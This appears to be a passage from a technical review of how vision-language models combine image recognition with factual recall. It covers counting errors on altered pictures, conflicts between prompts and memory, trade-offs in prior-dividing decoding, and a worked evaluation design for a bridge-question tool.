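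Back-patching has worked better on text. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) studied questions with two linked steps, such as finding a bridge's architect and then the architect's birthplace. Moving a vector from a later layer back to an earlier one often produced an answer the model had missed. Models therefore can fail to combine two steps even without an image. *ImplicitHop* (2026) reports that three large models, with reasoning switched off, combined two facts from memory only 37% to 64% of the time, although they could recall each fact separately. When the prompt supplied the facts, they succeeded at least 94% of the time. A picture makes the task harder because the model also has to work out what the first fact is about.

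### Seeing or knowing?

Reasoning before answering should reduce the delay between the two steps. Recognition itself may now be the main problem for models that do this. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined four reasoning models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 12B. On average, 76.3% of the models' errors involved misidentifying the thing in the picture. Replacing the picture with the thing's name fixed 84.9% of those errors, or roughly two-thirds of all errors.

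Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, got nearly the opposite result with four other open models. The most common problem was usually that the model didn't know the fact it needed. On questions about plants and animals, 51% to 64% of all attempts failed even though the model passed a recognition test and was then given the name. Between 13% and 21% failed at first but succeeded once the question included the name.

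Part of the disagreement comes from the recognition tests. Khang Vo and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this a Pale Tussock Moth?", and three more with randomly chosen wrong names of the same general type. A model can pass this test without being able to name the moth unaided. But this doesn't explain why so many answers were still wrong after the researchers supplied the name. That is probably mostly because they removed every question that any of their models could answer from a blank picture, and because most of those models were older. A developer therefore can't assume that either step is the bottleneck for a new set of questions.

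The details a model notices also affect whether it recognizes the subject of a picture. Min and colleagues inserted a sentence into reasoning that had led to a wrong name. A distinctive clue, such as the keys that traditionally identify Saint Peter in paintings, raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, while a general description of the picture raised it by 2.1. The clues came from a model that knew the answer, and the researchers kept a clue only if another model could name the subject from it without seeing the picture. The experiment therefore shows that a good hint helps, but it doesn't show whether the tested models could have found one themselves.

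Names can also help with tasks that require no facts. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models match parts of two pictures better when the parts have familiar names, and that teaching the models arbitrary names for unfamiliar things closes a gap in how clearly they distinguish those things internally. Training directly on the matching task also works, so names are useful but not necessary.

### When the picture contradicts memory

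Recognising a familiar subject can prevent errors, but it can also cause them, because the model may answer based on what the subject normally looks like and miss what is different in the picture.

The five models that An Vo and colleagues tested failed to count the legs on altered animals, and they had the same problem with logos, flags, chessboards and optical illusions. Their average accuracy was 17.05% on the altered pictures and 0.44% on car logos with a changed element. Across all the tasks, 75.7% of the answers matched the familiar version, such as three stripes for an Adidas logo that had four.

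Newer models do better but still have the problem. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair showed an ordinary subject and a copy with a different number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones, below Gemma 4 31B's 64.6%.

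Random miscounts can't explain most of this drop. The questions had four options, so random errors would match the usual count about a third of the time, but 77% of the models' errors did. Models also gave the usual count more often when a part had been removed from the picture (64% to 67%) than when one had been added (22% to 36%). If this pattern holds for bridges, a model is more likely to miss the change when a tower has been edited out than when one has been added.

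Giving the usual count doesn't prove that the model noticed the change, but three experiments suggest that recognising the subject is part of the problem:

- An Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from altered pictures, which nearly doubled accuracy, adding 21 points. A plain background may also make the parts easier to see.
- Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which makes the subject harder to recognise. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points.
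- Alzahrani and colleagues also replaced the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" instead of "parrot". This made almost no difference, so the picture alone was enough to trigger the familiar answer.

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* finds that larger models aren't consistently more reliable. Showing a model the original picture as well as the altered one isn't a dependable remedy either. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that this raised GPT-5's accuracy on altered counts by 11.6 points, but only to 26.7%, and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 8.1 points on questions about whether an object was present.

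### When supplied text contradicts the picture or memory

Text in the prompt can strengthen a false expectation. When An Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name on an altered picture, such as "Adidas" on the four-striped logo, accuracy fell by another 2 to 6 points. The name was accurate, but it reinforced the usual count. Leading questions can do more damage. Khayatan and colleagues found this when they asked about a baseball cap that wasn't in the photo. To reduce such errors, they used preference optimisation on pairs of answers in which the better one usually rejects the false assumption. Pairs whose answers clearly differ count up to three times as much in training as pairs whose answers are nearly the same. The trained models kept or improved their performance on other visual tests.

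A supplied passage may instead contradict facts the model has learned about the subject of a picture. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave models false statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Tokyo", then asked about the subject, either naming it or showing a picture of it. They used only subjects that each model could identify and facts that it could recall without the false statement. The table shows the percentage of answers about buildings that came from memory rather than the false statement.

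| Model | Completion year, named | Completion year, shown | Country, named | Country, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 83.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 56.3 | 68.8 | 88.8 | 98.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 12.9 | 32.6 | 80.9 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 2.0 | 1.3 | 35.2 | 55.5 |

Models often relied more on memory when they saw the subject in an image than when they read its name. The difference is usually small for completion years, the kind of fact the bridge question asks for. A model may associate a building more closely with its country than with the year it was completed.

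Paraselli and colleagues also trace this difference to slow recognition. When the question names the building, the model can connect the name with the passage in the early layers and suppress its stored facts about the building. When the question shows a picture instead, the model makes this connection later, after it has already retrieved those facts. The researchers tested this explanation with back-patching, which moved later visual vectors into the first layer. Answers to questions with pictures then became much more like answers to questions with names, which supports the explanation.

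This finding may be compatible with Venhoff and colleagues' argument that slow recognition prevents recall, because the two studies mostly concern different models. Venhoff and colleagues found the delay in LLaVA models but not in Gemma 3 12B, where Paraselli and colleagues found an 81-point gap for countries. Recognition in Gemma may happen early enough to retrieve a fact but too late to connect the picture with a name in the passage.

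An answer from memory is not necessarily an error here. The passages were false, so the answer from memory was the true one, and a sample prompt instructed the model to use both "the context information and your knowledge" without specifying which to follow when they conflict.

### Does helping one target hurt the other?

Hu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Reliance in Text Generation*, propose a remedy that shows how weakening the language prior could cost a model useful knowledge. It predicts the next word with the informative visual tokens and again without them, then divides the first probability by the second:

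new probability ∝ P(word | image and text) ÷ P(word | text)

The method assumes that, without the image, all plausible words should be equally likely. That is reasonable if the user asks for the colour of a car, but not if the text already names a bridge and the next word is its opening year. The table uses invented probabilities and treats a year as one token.

| Year | With the photo | Text alone, bridge named | After division | Text alone, "this bridge" | After division |
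|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 60% | 60% | 33% | 5% | 60% |
| 2003 | 25% | 25% | 33% | 5% | 25% |
| 1998 | 15% | 15% | 33% | 5% | 15% |

If the text names the bridge, the photo adds nothing about the year, so the predictions with and without the photo are the same, and dividing one by the other removes the model's knowledge of the year. If the text says only "this bridge", the model needs the photo to identify the bridge, so the right year survives the division. This method therefore conflicts with another remedy, having the model write the name first. That helps the model recall the year, but once the name is in the text, dividing would remove the year as if it were bias.

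Dividing out the prior could also spoil a sensible guess, such as taking a grey blur beside a keyboard for a mouse. Suppose the context makes a mouse four times as likely as a stapler, and the pixels fit a stapler 1.5 times as well as a mouse. With both kinds of evidence, the chance that it is a mouse is 4 ÷ (4 + 1.5), or about 73%. After division only the pixels count, so the chance falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 1.5), or 40%, and the model would name the stapler instead.

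These examples show that such harm is possible, but not how often it occurs. Hu and colleagues tested their method on POPE, CHAIR and a third visual benchmark, none of which measures recall of named facts without an image. VCD's results on POPE don't measure this either. Agrawal and colleagues' method of blending image information into every word of the prompt deserves particular scrutiny because, by design, it changes word vectors that the language model learned from text. Its headline gains are all on visual tests.

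Some gentler changes have done little or no harm so far. Alzahrani and colleagues told models that pictures might be altered and that they should count only what they saw. Accuracy on altered pictures rose by 4.3 points, with little effect on ordinary ones. However, both sets of questions were about the picture, so the results don't show whether the same instruction would disrupt answers to a question such as "How many ears do rabbits normally have?"

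Min and colleagues provide evidence that training a model to recognize things in pictures can also improve its answers to knowledge questions about them. Their method, ClueRL, rewards correct names and gives extra credit to the words in the model's reasoning that state a distinctive clue. They trained two Qwen3.5 models only to name things in pictures. Recognition improved by 1.9 and 2.1 points, and answers to knowledge questions improved by 2.0 and 1.6. Average scores on a general visual benchmark also rose, although the larger model's score on one group of questions fell by 1.4 points. All of these tests used images, so the models may have become less accurate on text-only facts.

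There is little direct evidence on whether visual training changes truthfulness on text. Venhoff and colleagues' comparison can't isolate the effect of visual training, because they changed both the model and the form of the question. The LLaVA models may have forgotten facts during visual training, or kept them but failed to recall them from a picture. Asking the vision-language models the same questions with the subject named in text would separate these explanations. Visual training evidently doesn't always damage recall, since Qwen2.5-VL 72B answered 53% of the questions from pictures and its text model answered 49% from names. But Qwen2.5-VL trained on over four trillion additional tokens, which may have taught it new facts.

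There is also little sign that better factual recall by itself improves the use of images. Gemini 3 Pro made a large gain in recall on the FACTS Leaderboard but none on images. However, this result compares two finished products, so it can't show what would happen if a developer trained one model on more facts and changed nothing else.

### A worked design for the bridge question

A developer building a tool for questions about bridges could start by deciding what settles each claim.

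| Claim | Reference | Conflict policy |
|---|---|---|
| The photo shows the Rio–Antirrio Bridge | The photo, compared with identified pictures | Clear visual evidence overrides the user's caption |
| The bridge opened in 2004 | A reliable record of the opening | The record overrides memory and the caption |
| The photo shows three towers | The photo | The photo overrides memory |
| The real bridge has four towers | A reliable description of the bridge | The description overrides the photo |

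If the photo doesn't contain enough detail to identify the bridge, the tool should ask where the user took it before searching for a date.

The developer then needs separate tests for recognition and recall, as well as a test of the whole answer. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes a similar separation. A model may be able to describe a nadaswaram, a wind instrument with a flaring bell, yet fail to recognise one in a picture. For bridges, the tests could run as follows, using photos of many different bridges:

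1. **Blank picture.** Ask when "this bridge" opened, with a white image in place of the photo, and remove any bridge for which the model still gives the right year.
2. **Recognition.** Show the photo and ask for the bridge's name. If the developer also uses yes-or-no questions, the wrong names should belong to similar bridges, because random ones are too easy to reject.
3. **Recall.** Give the name without the photo and ask when the bridge opened, using several wordings.
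4. **Whole answer.** Show the photo and ask when the bridge opened, without giving the name.
5. **Whole answer, name first.** Repeat the fourth test, but tell the model to name the bridge before it gives the year.

Suppose 200 bridges remain after the first test. These invented results show how many the model recognises and how many opening years it recalls.

| | Recalls the year from the name | Doesn't recall the year |
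|---|---|---|
| Recognises the photo | 90 | 50 |
| Doesn't recognise the photo | 30 | 30 |

The model answers the whole question correctly for 63 bridges, all in the first group, giving an overall accuracy of 31.5%. The separate results give a better idea of what to fix. For 27 bridges, the model can identify the bridge in the photo and recall the year but fails to connect them, so having it name the bridge first may help. For 50, it needs a source for the date. For 30, it needs better recognition, and for the other 30 it needs both.

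Khang Vo and colleagues tried a similar way of matching remedies to errors. Before the model answered, probes predicted the likely failure from its internal numbers, and GPT-5 then repaired the image, identified the subject, rewrote the question or supplied facts. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points. Much of that gain came from supplying facts, and the probes were barely better than chance at telling a missing fact from one the model had learned but did not retrieve. It is therefore worth comparing this kind of system with a simpler one that gives every question the same outside help.

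Before adopting any remedy, the developer should test it on the original questions and on four other sets that could reveal side effects: questions that name the bridge and ask for its opening year without a photo, questions about the number of towers in ordinary photos, the same questions about edited photos, and questions about blurred objects that people can identify from context. The developer should total the results for each set separately, because an average could hide a loss in one of them.

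Suppose a decoding method is tested on 200 counting questions about edited photos. It corrects 30 wrong answers and makes 6 right answers wrong, for a net gain of 12 percentage points. On 200 questions about the opening years of named bridges, it corrects 4 answers and makes 14 wrong, for a net loss of 5 points. The standard error of that loss is about √(4 + 14) ÷ 200, or 2.1 points, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The developer could use the method only while the model describes what the photo shows, and use ordinary decoding or a search to get the year.
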